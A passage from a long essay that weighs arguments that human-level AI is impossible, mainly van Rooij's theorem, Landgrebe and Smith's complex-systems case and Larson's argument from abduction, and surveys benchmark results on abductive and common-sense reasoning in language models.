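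Written language is another counterexample. A random string of bits is almost never a sensible answer to a question, so a program that answers sensibly even 1% of the time does far better than chance. Language models plainly meet the theorem's low standard for ordinary written questions, although van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing AI systems fail to meet even that.

The proof might be repaired by showing that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, but Guerzhoy replies that it is highly structured. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and their sentences mostly obey those of grammar. Another repair would be to find some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. With pen and paper, people can encrypt a message so that neither a machine nor another person could predict the result without the key. A machine's failure to predict it would therefore not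 make the machine worse than a person.

Any repair to the proof would also need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Van Rooij and colleagues define *B*ₛ as the behaviours people may display, but give it no property that distinguishes people from an arbitrary source of data. Without such a property, nobody can prove that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn.

A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. Averaged over all possible patterns, all methods perform equally well, but convolutional neural networks do well on photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. A method with the right bias could similarly learn human behaviour quickly while failing on most other patterns. Guerzhoy accepts that engineers may never find that bias, and presents inductive bias as an obstacle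 to repairing the proof, not as the error in it.

Guerzhoy replied to van Rooij and colleagues in 2026 in the journal that had published their paper, and they do not appear to have published an answer.

Even the valid part of the proof depends on an assumption. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), Guerzhoy notes that such results require P ≠ NP or something similar. P ≠ NP is roughly the claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Most computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy adds that anyone who thinks no physical process can tractably produce human-level language has to explain how the Earth produced it, which would mean either that P = NP or that something exponentially unlikely happened here.

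Shulman and Bostrom's point about observers weakens that argument, because the inhabitants of the one lucky planet would be there to ask the question. Children are a better example, since luck cannot explain why nearly all of them learn to talk within a few years. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would apply to every way of learning that behaviour, including a child's. Evolution did give children a head start, as a defender could reply, but that head start is an inductive bias, and engineers can try to build one into a machine.

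So the Ingenia theorem does not show that human-level AI is infeasible. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is feasible, and agrees that no one has proved it is inevitable.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith first set out their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from "complex systems", which include all living things. Complex systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system, and conclude that no computer can reproduce human intelligence, which is the product of one.

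They support this formally with the concept of ergodicity. A system is ergodic if its possible states cannot be split into two regions, each with a probability above zero, that the system never moves between. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average of a quantity along one path, over a long enough time, equals its average over all possible states. In a bottle of water at rest, for example, following one molecule for long enough gives the same averages as observing all the molecules at once. A process is non-ergodic if the two averages differ, or if the average over time never settles.

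Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the economist and physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% per round (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05). But a single player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, a player who started with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,150, but one with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the expected wealth.

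Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. A learning program minimises its average error on its training data, and its developers use that error to estimate how well it will perform in use. The estimate is reliable only if the training data and the later data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the later data will always come from a different distribution. They argue that good performance in training therefore "provides no guarantee as to future performance", and conclude that no sample of human behaviour can ever be adequate for training.

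### Testing the step from non-ergodicity to impossibility

The gamble is a poor example of something mathematics cannot model, because two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. A program could learn it from a single player's record, because although the player's wealth is non-ergodic, the factor by which it changes is ergodic. In the long run, every player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 in half the rounds and by 0.6 in the other half. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example "does not generalise to real complex systems". But it shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, so non-ergodicity alone cannot be what makes complex systems impossible to model.

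A non-ergodic process can also be easy to predict from experience. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The average over both coins is 50% heads, but every run settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet a program can almost always identify the coin from twenty tosses and then predict each later toss with 90% accuracy.

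The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove that machines will fail. A doctor who trained before a new disease appeared has no guarantee of treating it well, but may still do so. Landgrebe and Smith predict more definitely that machines will be unable to cope with text sequences absent from their training material. There is already a counterexample in mathematics. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved an open conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model succeeded in 48% of attempts with the most computing power that OpenAI reported. It could not have copied the disproof from its training data, because nobody had found one.

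A defender could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike a playground full of children. The distinction is fair, but it narrows the claim from all machines to particular tasks, and experiments can test whether machines fail at those.

### Universal approximation and the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

One common objection to Landgrebe and Smith relies on the universal approximation theorem. A neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain to any desired accuracy if it is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is such a function from inputs to outputs, some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith correctly answer that the theorem does not show that training will find that network, which is enough to defeat the objection.

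They add that the theorem assumes a stable function on a bounded domain, whereas the world keeps changing and presenting new situations. This argument is less convincing, because in the two-coin example the best prediction differs from one run to the next, but the rule for deriving it from the tosses so far never changes.

Another objection starts from physics. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He showed that an ordinary Turing machine cannot do this for quantum systems, and proposed a universal quantum computer that could. If the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer could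 simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. They also point out that a simulation would need the brain's exact starting state and its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a quantum system changes. This would require specifying about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but a weaker one to the emulation Chalmers proposes, which only has to reproduce the brain's approximate patterns of behaviour.

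Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment. But every person is also a single path and cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a competent engineer would do that engineer's work, which is all that human-level AI requires.

Landgrebe and Smith say their view is compatible with a brain being simulable in principle, because they deny only that anyone could obtain the necessary models in practice. This is much weaker than a proof of mathematical impossibility. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, also argues that their book lacks such a proof, since even if no known mathematics can model complex systems, it doesn't follow that no mathematics ever could. A proof of the stronger claim would derive a contradiction from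 the assumption that a model exists, just as the halting problem proof derives one from the assumption that a program can decide whether every other program will stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, which instead cites the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." This forecast about mathematics may be right, but it leaves open the possibility that someone will make the discovery.

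### Whether a machine has to model a person

Even if nobody could ever model a brain, human-level AI might still be possible, because it doesn't have to be a model of a brain. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a person, which means going through the same internal steps, from simulating one, which means producing the same results by any method. Human-level AI requires at most simulation. Since people differ in ability, a machine also only needs to perform within the human range, not match a particular brain. *Automating the practice of science* gives the example of aeroplanes, which get better lift than birds without flapping their wings. It also notes that language models write coherent text although nobody fully understands how people do it.

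Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and cite the effects of brain disease and psychoactive drugs. Those effects show that a brain needs its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts, just as a bird's need for feathers does not show that an aeroplane needs them.

Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of accuracy, which requires self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard, and a car that has fewer serious accidents than they do is safer, even if nobody can prove that it will never crash. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that their argument depends on perfection, saying that nobody can model even a parrot's response to a new situation at any level of exactness. But this again assumes that engineers must model the parrot, when they could instead train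 a machine to respond well to new situations.

People also learn from a limited sample of the past in a world that keeps changing, so if non-ergodic data made competence impossible, people could not be competent either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. If responding adequately requires an adequate model of the world, then brains have one, so such models are possible. If it does not, a machine might not need one either.

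They can escape this dilemma by insisting that only computers depend on mathematical models. But a program, though a mathematical object, need not be a model of the world or of a brain. A chess program can beat a grandmaster without being a model of one. Their remaining claim is that brains handle new situations in a way that no program can. Like Larson's claim about abduction, this has to be settled by experiment rather than proof.

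### Whether "AGI" is well defined

*The Relativity of AGI* argues that calling a system "AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on resources such as time and computing power. Its proof is that a system that can prove theorems but cannot plan a journey will pass a test consisting only of theorems and fail one consisting only of journeys. The paper does not try to prove that AGI is impossible.

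The point applies equally to "no machine will ever achieve AGI" and "AGI is inevitable", but it is not evidence that either claim is false.

The paper goes further and claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but its proof shows only that a large enough change can. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, and a particular system fails 1%. To disqualify it, more of the tasks it fails would have to replace slightly more than 4% of the test. Many people who pass an exam would fail it after a similar change.

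*The Relativity of AGI* also argues that no computable procedure can correctly certify AGI in every case, and that a system cannot reliably certify itself. It concludes that any plan for self-improving AI that relies on such certificates is ill-posed. This limits what a system could prove about itself, but not how capable it could become. Developers improve chess programs by playing each new version against the old one, without a procedure that can judge every possible program.

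## Larson's argument from abduction

Larson argues that general intelligence requires a kind of inference that nobody knows how to give a machine, and that better versions of today's systems will not acquire it. If he is right, the path reading is false, though he does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is impossible.

He explained the case in two interviews. One, TechTalks' *Abductive inference* (2021), also appeared as The Next Web's *Common sense is a huge blind spot for AI developers* (2021). The other is Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021). Together with the passages of his book that reviewers quote, the interviews give the following argument:

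1. General intelligence requires abduction, the inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.
2. AI researchers first built systems that use deduction, and since about 2000 they have mostly built systems that use induction.
3. The three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so no combination of deduction and induction produces abduction.
4. Nobody has a theory of abduction that a programmer could turn into a program.
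5. Therefore success at narrow tasks, such as playing chess or labelling photographs, is not progress along a path to human-level AI.

The conclusion explains why a long run of better results did not impress Larson. He writes in the book that researchers who achieve them are "picking the low-hanging fruit", and they can keep improving their results without getting any closer to human-level AI.

### Peirce's schema

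Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, give the form of abduction derived from Peirce. We observe B, we know that B would follow if A were true, and so we tentatively infer A. This would be a fallacy as a deduction, because many other things could also have led to B, but it is legitimate as abduction because the conclusion is only that A is worth investigating.

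The schema leaves out the hard part, which is thinking of A. In TechTalks' version of the wet street, you step outside, see that the road is wet and assume it has rained. But the sun is out and the sidewalk is dry, so you drop the idea. Then you notice a road-washing tanker parked nearby and conclude that it wet the street. Floridi and colleagues call the ability to think of such explanations weak abduction, and the ability to choose between them strong abduction, or inference to the best explanation.

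The choice is easy to express as arithmetic. Suppose recent rain was twenty times as likely as a recent visit from the tanker. Either would have wet the road, so the wet road leaves the odds at twenty to one. Suppose also that rain leaves the sidewalk dry 1% of the time, and the tanker 80% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, we multiply each side of the odds by its probability of a dry sidewalk, which gives 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 for rain and 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the tanker. Given the dry sidewalk, the tanker is four times as likely as rain.

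This calculation could not have produced the idea of the tanker. Larson holds that people constantly guess plausible hypotheses out of "a background of effectively infinite possibilities", not only when they are investigating something. *Ghosts in the machine* (Broad, 2021) retells one of his examples, the sentence "the box is in the pen". A reader who knows how big boxes are will guess that this pen is an enclosure, but Google Translate translated "pen" into French as *stylo*, a pen for writing.

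### Why Larson rejects earlier attempts at abduction

In the 1980s and 1990s, some AI researchers did work on abduction, and they developed abductive logic programming. The programmer writes a set of rules and a list of possible assumptions. Given an observation, the program searches for assumptions that, together with the rules, would imply it. For example, if the rules are that rain wets streets and that tankers wet streets, the program returns "rain" or "tanker" when given a wet street. Speaking to TechTalks, Larson dismissed these systems as "reformulations of logic programming, which is a variant of deduction."

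Bayesian networks came next in Larson's account. They are diagrams of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. A program can use one to calculate, for example, which disease most probably explains a patient's symptoms. Floridi and colleagues regard this as effectively inference to the best explanation, while Larson regards it as a variant of induction. In the book he calls such methods "abduction in name only".

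He has a point, because in both methods a person has already listed the possible explanations. If nobody listed a burst fire hydrant, the program will never suggest one. But his labels don't fit, because an abductive logic program returns an assumption that may be false, which no deduction from true premises can do. By Larson's own definition this is abduction, over a short, closed list. People seem to do it over a very long, open one. Researchers might reduce that difference of scale by finding a way to draw on far more background knowledge, whereas they could never reduce a difference in logical form.

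Larson insists that abduction differs in form from deduction and induction. He calls attempts to get around abduction the "inference trap". His example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining hand-written knowledge with machine learning. He writes that attempts to combine deduction and induction are "always doomed to fail" in open-ended tasks such as understanding language.

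### The intelligence error

Larson thinks the field neglected abduction because of an early mistake about human intelligence. He told Mind Matters that in the 1930s Alan Turing distinguished a mathematician's ingenuity, the ability to work out the steps of a proof, from insight, the ability to decide which parts of mathematics are interesting to think about. Turing did not think insight was mechanical. By 1950, when he proposed conversation as a test of machine intelligence, he had dropped the distinction and was treating intelligence as problem-solving.

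Larson calls this the "intelligence error" and finds it in present-day AI too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defines intelligence as the efficient pursuit of objectives. According to The New Atlantis, Larson objects that this definition covers everything from Einstein rethinking physics to a daisy turning towards the sun.

This is a reasonable complaint about the definition, and a narrow definition can mislead researchers. But what a machine can do doesn't depend on what its designers believed about intelligence. If insight matters, people must use it in tasks such as choosing a research question, and anyone can compare a machine with people on those tasks.

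### Good's argument and the missing blueprint

Larson also thinks Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine to design a better one. In 2023 he told Moritz, in *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*, that the mathematician John von Neumann had ruled out planned self-improvement. According to this argument, a machine would need a blueprint of the better machine to build it on purpose, and if it already had the blueprint, it would have nothing left to discover. Larson asked Moritz how he would make a more intelligent copy of himself.

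Von Neumann is an odd authority for this view, since he suggested in a 1948 lecture that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves. The argument would also rule out something engineers have already done. The engineers at DeepMind could not have beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and they had no blueprint of a strategy that would. They built a training process that found one, and their program AlphaGo beat him in 2016. Larson makes an exception for improvement that is "purely random", but trial and error tries variations and keeps the ones that work, so it is neither purely random nor planned in detail. An AI system could use it to improve its successor, just as engineers do.

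This doesn't justify Good's "unquestionably", because each search may find less than the one before. Larson also observed that nobody had seen a machine improve itself and the improved machine then do the same. That was a fair objection in 2023, but later observations could remove it.

Larson also takes a more general argument about prediction from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue*. To predict the wheel a year before its invention, you would have to know what a wheel is, and then you would already have invented it. Larson concludes that nobody can say human-level AI is twenty or thirty years away because, as he told Moritz, "we either know what it is or we don't".

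The argument works against anyone who claims to know an invention's design in advance, but it is weaker against someone who predicts only that a problem will be solved. In 1961, for example, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon within the decade, before engineers had designed the craft that would land there. If nobody can predict inventions, pessimists can't predict that one is a long way off either.

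### What the word "abduction" covers

Several reviewers thought the book relied too heavily on the vague word "abduction". Broad notes that Larson uses it for common sense, guesswork and intuition alike. A reviewer for the Independent Institute calls it a kind of catch-all for human intelligence, and points out that philosophers still disagree about the exact form of abduction. The reviewer also doubts that Larson has justified his claim that abduction "sits at the center of all intelligence". Even a sympathetic reviewer, in Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, wished that Larson had said more about abduction in a podcast on the book.

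The vagueness matters because the argument works only if "abduction" has the same meaning throughout. If it means a leap as great as Copernicus's, machines in 2021 certainly could not do it, but most people cannot do it either, so human-level AI would not require it.

Suppose instead that abduction means any guess that goes beyond the raw data. Larson follows Peirce in saying that even seeing an azalea as an azalea is an abductive guess. Everyone can do this, but image-recognition programs had also been labelling flowers for years when Larson's book came out. Larson himself told Moritz that people "obviously" use something like a neural network to recognise images. If he is right on both points, neural networks can do at least some abduction.

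The argument works best if "abduction" means something in between, the everyday ability to find a sensible explanation for something unexpected. Nearly everyone has this ability, and the machines of 2021 were bad at it. William Hasselberger, who reviewed the book for The New Atlantis, doubts that even this is the core of common sense. He thinks people understand a conversation or a play because things matter to them, and that nothing matters to machines. But he also points out that this kind of detective work has a well-defined objective, such as the right reading of an ambiguous sentence, so one can imagine training an algorithm to reach it. Although he thinks Larson's critique of AI does not go far enough, his remark is one of the best reasons to doubt that abduction is beyond machines.

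### Whether two kinds of inference can produce a third

In the TechTalks interview that The Next Web republished, Larson said that the three kinds of inference "don't reduce to each other and can't be combined to get a third". The second claim doesn't follow from the first. In elementary logic, neither "and" nor "not" can produce "or" alone, but together they can, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not-A and not-B)". To show that deduction and induction can't combine into abduction, Larson would need an argument about those two in particular.

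Philosophers also dispute the distinction. Floridi and colleagues report that some regard inference to the best explanation as an informal version of Bayesian reasoning, the kind of multiplication that favoured the tanker over rain. Others, such as Igor Douven, think it differs from Bayesian reasoning and may be better.

Even if the distinction were perfectly sharp, we could infer little about machines from it. Every step of a machine-learning program is arithmetic, done exactly by the rules. In that sense the program only performs deduction, yet Larson accepts that such programs perform induction. If they can do that with only deductive steps, the logical form of a program's steps doesn't limit the kind of inference the whole program can perform. Similarly, natural selection produced brains that form hypotheses, though it forms none itself.

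Larson's claim that AI has relied first on deduction and then on induction describes how people made the systems. A developer who trains a network to predict text is using an inductive method, but that does not settle what the trained network does with a new story about a wet street.

### Programming an ability and training it

Larson, who builds AI systems, told Mind Matters that "nobody has a clue" how to do abduction. He was probably right if he meant writing abduction down as a set of rules. Nobody could list the rules people use to tell faces apart either, but engineers solved that problem by training networks on examples. Larson himself gives face recognition as a success of machine learning.

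According to the Independent Institute's review, Larson argues that computers don't have human-level intelligence because it requires abductive inference, which no one knows how to program. The conclusion follows only if a computer can't have an ability unless people know how to program it, but machine learning gives computers abilities that people don't know how to program.

Larson replies that training can't produce this ability. Machine learning draws on the past, he argues, so "the inferences have to be in the data". Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and is wrong because Australia has black ones. Conversation is full of such exceptions. Larson said that having a machine ingest a million earlier conversations to work out what to say next "just won't work".

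This is the most important claim in his argument, because it is a testable claim about what trained systems can do. Pietsch, a philosopher of science, thinks language models already refute the simple version of it. They infer general laws from their training text and use them to write meaningful word sequences that don't appear in it. In Pietsch's view this is still induction, but of a more powerful kind than counting swans. If so, Larson was right that these systems rely on induction but underestimated what induction can do.

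Floridi and colleagues defend a position closer to Larson's. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next and does not check them against the world. It can suggest explanations because its training text is full of them. Floridi and colleagues conclude that it only appears to perform abduction, because it can't tell which explanations are true unless engineers connect it to some other system. They think the need for such a system proves that the model doesn't perform abduction itself.

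Whether a language model can perform abduction by itself doesn't matter for the question of inevitability. If a model connected to a laboratory or a program that runs code can propose explanations and test them, the combined system performs abduction, and the path reading covers whatever systems developers build. The training objective doesn't settle whether a model can perform abduction, either. To predict the end of a detective story it has never seen, a model has to favour the culprit who fits the clues, by whatever internal process. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this reliably on new cases.

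### "No known path" and "no path"

Larson's evidence was about what researchers knew when he wrote, and his conclusion can't go beyond it. The Independent Institute's reviewer found a compelling case that abduction is hard to program but no solid argument that programming it is impossible, and suggested changing "Can't" to "Don't" in the book's subtitle, "Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do". Dembski, in *Review of Erik Larson's THE MYTH OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, agrees with Larson but also says only that abduction has no adequate computational form "for now".

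Larson also answers the claim that we are already on the path to human-level AI with "We have not", which is a stronger claim than that nobody knows a path. We could be on one without knowing it, so a lack of theory in 2021 could not establish his claim.

The weaker claim still counts against inevitability on the path reading, which requires certainty that present methods lead to human-level AI. In 2021 nobody had grounds for that certainty, because nobody could say how those methods would come to handle common sense. Larson was right to reject the inevitability claim, even though his reasons don't show that the methods couldn't lead to human-level AI.

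### What Larson has said since

ChatGPT appeared the year after Larson said that learning from earlier conversations wouldn't work. *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (Horgan, 2023) reports an October 2023 talk in which Larson said that ChatGPT had surprised him. It had also overcome language problems that he had expected, in his book, to last for some time. He considered whether enough data and computing power could simulate all that "fancy-schmancy world knowledge", but concluded that AI does need it. ChatGPT invented causal links between unrelated events, and nobody could predict which questions would make it fail. He thought it was probably a dead end as a route to superintelligence.

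By April 2026 Larson's main objection had changed. *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (Larson, 2026) focuses on grounding, the problem of how a word such as "cup" comes to refer to a particular cup on a table. He argues that text is written by people whose words already refer to things, and that a system trained on it learns how the words go together but not what they refer to. More text won't help, because "Correlation does not turn into reference by getting bigger." Infants learn about objects from far less data by handling them.

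Larson draws from this the testable prediction that models will do worse on slightly unfamiliar physical problems, such as an object balanced in an unusual way. He also says this is why self-driving cars don't work, which is too strong, since driverless taxis were already carrying paying passengers in several American cities. His objection applies mainly to learning from static records. If infants acquire grounding by acting on the world and seeing what happens, engineers can try to train robots the same way, though it is debatable whether that would extend present methods or replace them.

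In July 2026 Larson went further than he had in 2023. He wrote that AI had made a "quantum jump" in his own field of language processing, and that Anthropic's model had "impressively" answered the questions he had offered in the book as notorious challenges. But he was disappointed that the progress had come from letting a network consider all the words in a sentence at once, and then adding enormous amounts of text and computing power, rather than from a theory of abduction. He called the new design "a tweak" and said that people had learned nothing interesting from it about themselves or where their intelligence comes from.

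He may be right about that, but the path reading is a claim about what machines will be able to do, and it could be true even if nobody learned anything about the human mind. The admission causes a problem for the book's argument, because Larson had used those questions to show that understanding language takes abduction. If a model answered them by induction alone, they didn't require abduction, and he loses much of his evidence that general intelligence does. If they did require abduction, training produced it without a theory of it.

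Larson could reply that the model had seen the answers. He is part of a class action against Anthropic, which he says used the book as training material, so the questions may no longer be a fair test. Questions that no model has seen would be a better test.

Larson still holds this diagnosis. His next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with Ng, argues for AI that supports human judgement instead of imitating it. According to the publisher's description, most leading models still rely on "statistical induction at scale", without any grasp of meaning. The book has not yet been published. A listing from April 2026 gave a release date of 27 October 2026. Larson wrote in July that MIT Press would probably publish it in January, while another bookseller lists it for 11 May 2027.

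## Tests of abduction and common sense in language models

Larson predicted that a system trained on data could not infer explanations, because it could only draw on past cases. Researchers began testing language models on this ability before his book came out and have continued since. Models have improved so fast that the year of each test matters nearly as much as the score.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

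In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that uses pairs of sentences differing by a word or two. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). The grammar is the same in both, so a reader has to know how objects fit into containers to tell what "it" means. The reader is also choosing between two explanations of why the trophy didn't fit, which is abduction on a small scale.

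Random guessing scores 50% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result, 57.1%, to 2018. In 2019 a language model called RoBERTa, after extra training on similar problems, scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) called their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, although one of them, Gary Marcus, is a prominent critic of deep learning.

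A system trained on text had passed a test that critics thought required common sense, but the test turned out to require less of it than they had thought. Researchers therefore learned less about common sense from the result than they had hoped. Systems could exploit weaknesses in the questions. In "The dog dropped the ball because it was made of rubber", for example, a program could correctly answer that "it" means the ball just because "rubber" appears near "ball" more often than near "dog". Some researchers suggested requiring systems to pick the right reason for their answer too, but this would have made the questions even harder to write.

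### Choosing the better explanation

In 2020 Chandra Bhagavatula and colleagues published a test of abduction. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) describes how they built it. They took the beginnings and endings of short everyday stories and asked people to write what might have happened in between. Other people then changed each explanation slightly to make it wrong. Test-takers see the beginning, the ending and two explanations, and pick the better explanation.

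*Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model Bhagavatula and colleagues trained chose correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people. Part of that gap was deliberate, because the test's designers used BERT, another language model of the time, to find the pairs that were hardest to tell apart.

The gap has since closed. Sood and colleagues got 86.2% from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B without giving it any examples, though they warned that the test questions might have leaked into its training data. *Wiring the 'Why'*, an April 2026 survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, reported 87.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By November, the four larger models in *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) scored between 92.0% and 93.3% when they wrote out their reasoning first. They answered only fifty of the questions, so these scores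 amount to a tie with people.

Arthur ran a more careful comparison, giving 160 of these items to 120 people and eight models. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the story ends with "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance, and the official answer is the phone. People averaged 78.8%, and the models scored from 82.5% to 89.4%. People probably did worse than in 2020 partly because Arthur asked them to answer as quickly as they could while remaining accurate, so their score isn't the best people can do.

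Arthur also compared how long people took on each item with how much text each model wrote while reasoning about it. Longer stories take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length. For the seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the highest, and the length of its reasoning accounted for about 30% of the remaining variation in people's response times. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model but wrote out its steps on request, had the lowest correlation, 0.20.

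Abduction suits this comparison better than deduction, where a model could learn that certain forms of syllogism are hard and write more whenever it meets one. The form of Alec's story doesn't show how hard the problem is, so a model has to work through what each explanation would account for.

The models and the people also tended to fail on the same items. People correctly answered 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it missed. Arthur takes this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised the answers would get nearly everything right, but cannot rule out that the models had seen some items in training. Some items may also have no clear answer, which could explain why people do no better than chance on them. For example, if Alec had jumped up at the wrong moment, the other performers might also have had to pretend that it was part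 of the act.

These correlations don't prove that models and people reason in the same way. Critics made that objection in 2026, after de Varda and colleagues found similar correlations on seven other kinds of task in 2025. But Arthur also found that extra reasoning improved a model's answers, which is harder to explain if the reasoning is only padding. On the hardest third of the items, GPT-OSS-20B scored 53.8% with its reasoning effort set to low and 69.2% with it set to high.

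Short stories are an easy case, though. *AbductionBench* includes Jev, a commercial decision system that picks an option without writing any explanation. Jev scored 86.7% on the short stories but only 36.0% on True Detective, a set of long mysteries in which the solver has to combine many clues. The best language model scored 73.3% on True Detective, while people average 47% and the top solvers exceed 80%. In the survey, people scored 92.1% on MuSR, another set of murder mysteries, and the best model scored 68.0% when models had to answer from a single fixed prompt.

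### Thinking of an explanation

Larson considered thinking of an explanation the most mysterious step, and picking the better of two given explanations doesn't test it. *AbductionBench* covers both steps. It combines 27 existing datasets, from everyday stories to medical diagnosis and faults in computer systems. The eight language models tested were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. None was among the strongest models available at the time, and the smallest could run on a laptop.

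On the same short stories, the average score fell from 84.5% for choosing an explanation to 38.2% for producing one. On a second dataset, about everyday causes, it fell from 82.8% to 47.5%.

Some of this drop comes from the scoring. Random guessing gets half the two-way choices right, but it won't produce a sensible explanation. When a model produced its own explanation, another language model marked it right or wrong by comparing it with a single reference answer, so a good explanation that differed from the reference could be marked wrong.

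*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for abduction in particular. Suppose an unknown rule turns 1, 10 and 100 each into 1. The rule might be to reverse the digits, to divide the number by itself, or to answer 1 whatever the number. All three fit, and only further cases can separate them. Given 20, the first rule produces 2 and the others produce 1. Given 0, the second rule has no answer and the third still produces 1. The paper estimates that tests with a single official answer reject about 80% of the hypotheses that fit the observations equally well.

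For the short stories, the survey instead compared each model's explanation directly with a person's. GPT-5.4's explanation won 71.3% of the time. On a harder test, explaining unusual events, it won 84.0% of comparisons with people's original explanations and 61.5% with improved versions of them. A language model judge may favour machine-written prose, so these figures could be too high. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can't think of plausible explanations for everyday events.

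He and colleagues avoided both kinds of judge by using puzzles in which each hypothesis is a short program that they could run to check whether it reproduced the observations. Nine models, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, produced 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles. Only 17,835, or 35%, fitted all the observations, while 28,159 contradicted at least one, and the rest were unusable. Each model had to keep producing new hypotheses until it had made three bad ones, so every run included failures and the 35% isn't a success rate for first attempts. Even so, models with around 70 billion parameters did poorly, producing consistent hypotheses only about 20% of the time. All nine models are now more than a year old.

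A single reference answer is fairer in medicine, because a patient usually has one main illness. The eight models in *AbductionBench* averaged 37.8% at naming the diagnosis from a clinical case report, and GPT-5.6-Luna did best with 66.0%. They did far worse at tracing faults in cloud computing systems, where they had to choose which data to inspect and then name both the type of fault and the faulty component. The best score was 10.0%, and four of the eight models got nothing right. Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues do not say how people would do on these tasks. Most people would fail completely, but human-level AI would have to do about as well as people trained for the job.

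The survey also pooled results from three earlier studies that tested models on several kinds of reasoning. Median accuracy was 80.0% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 28.8% for induction. The datasets differ too much for a firm ranking. Still, the results are a problem for Larson's argument that today's systems rely on induction and lack abduction. If low scores proved that models lacked a kind of inference, these would prove that they lacked induction too.

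### Giving up a wrong explanation

Abduction requires the ability to revise a conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. One dataset in *AbductionBench* tests this by asking a model to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks. The evidence arrives in four to six instalments, and the model names a suspect after each one.

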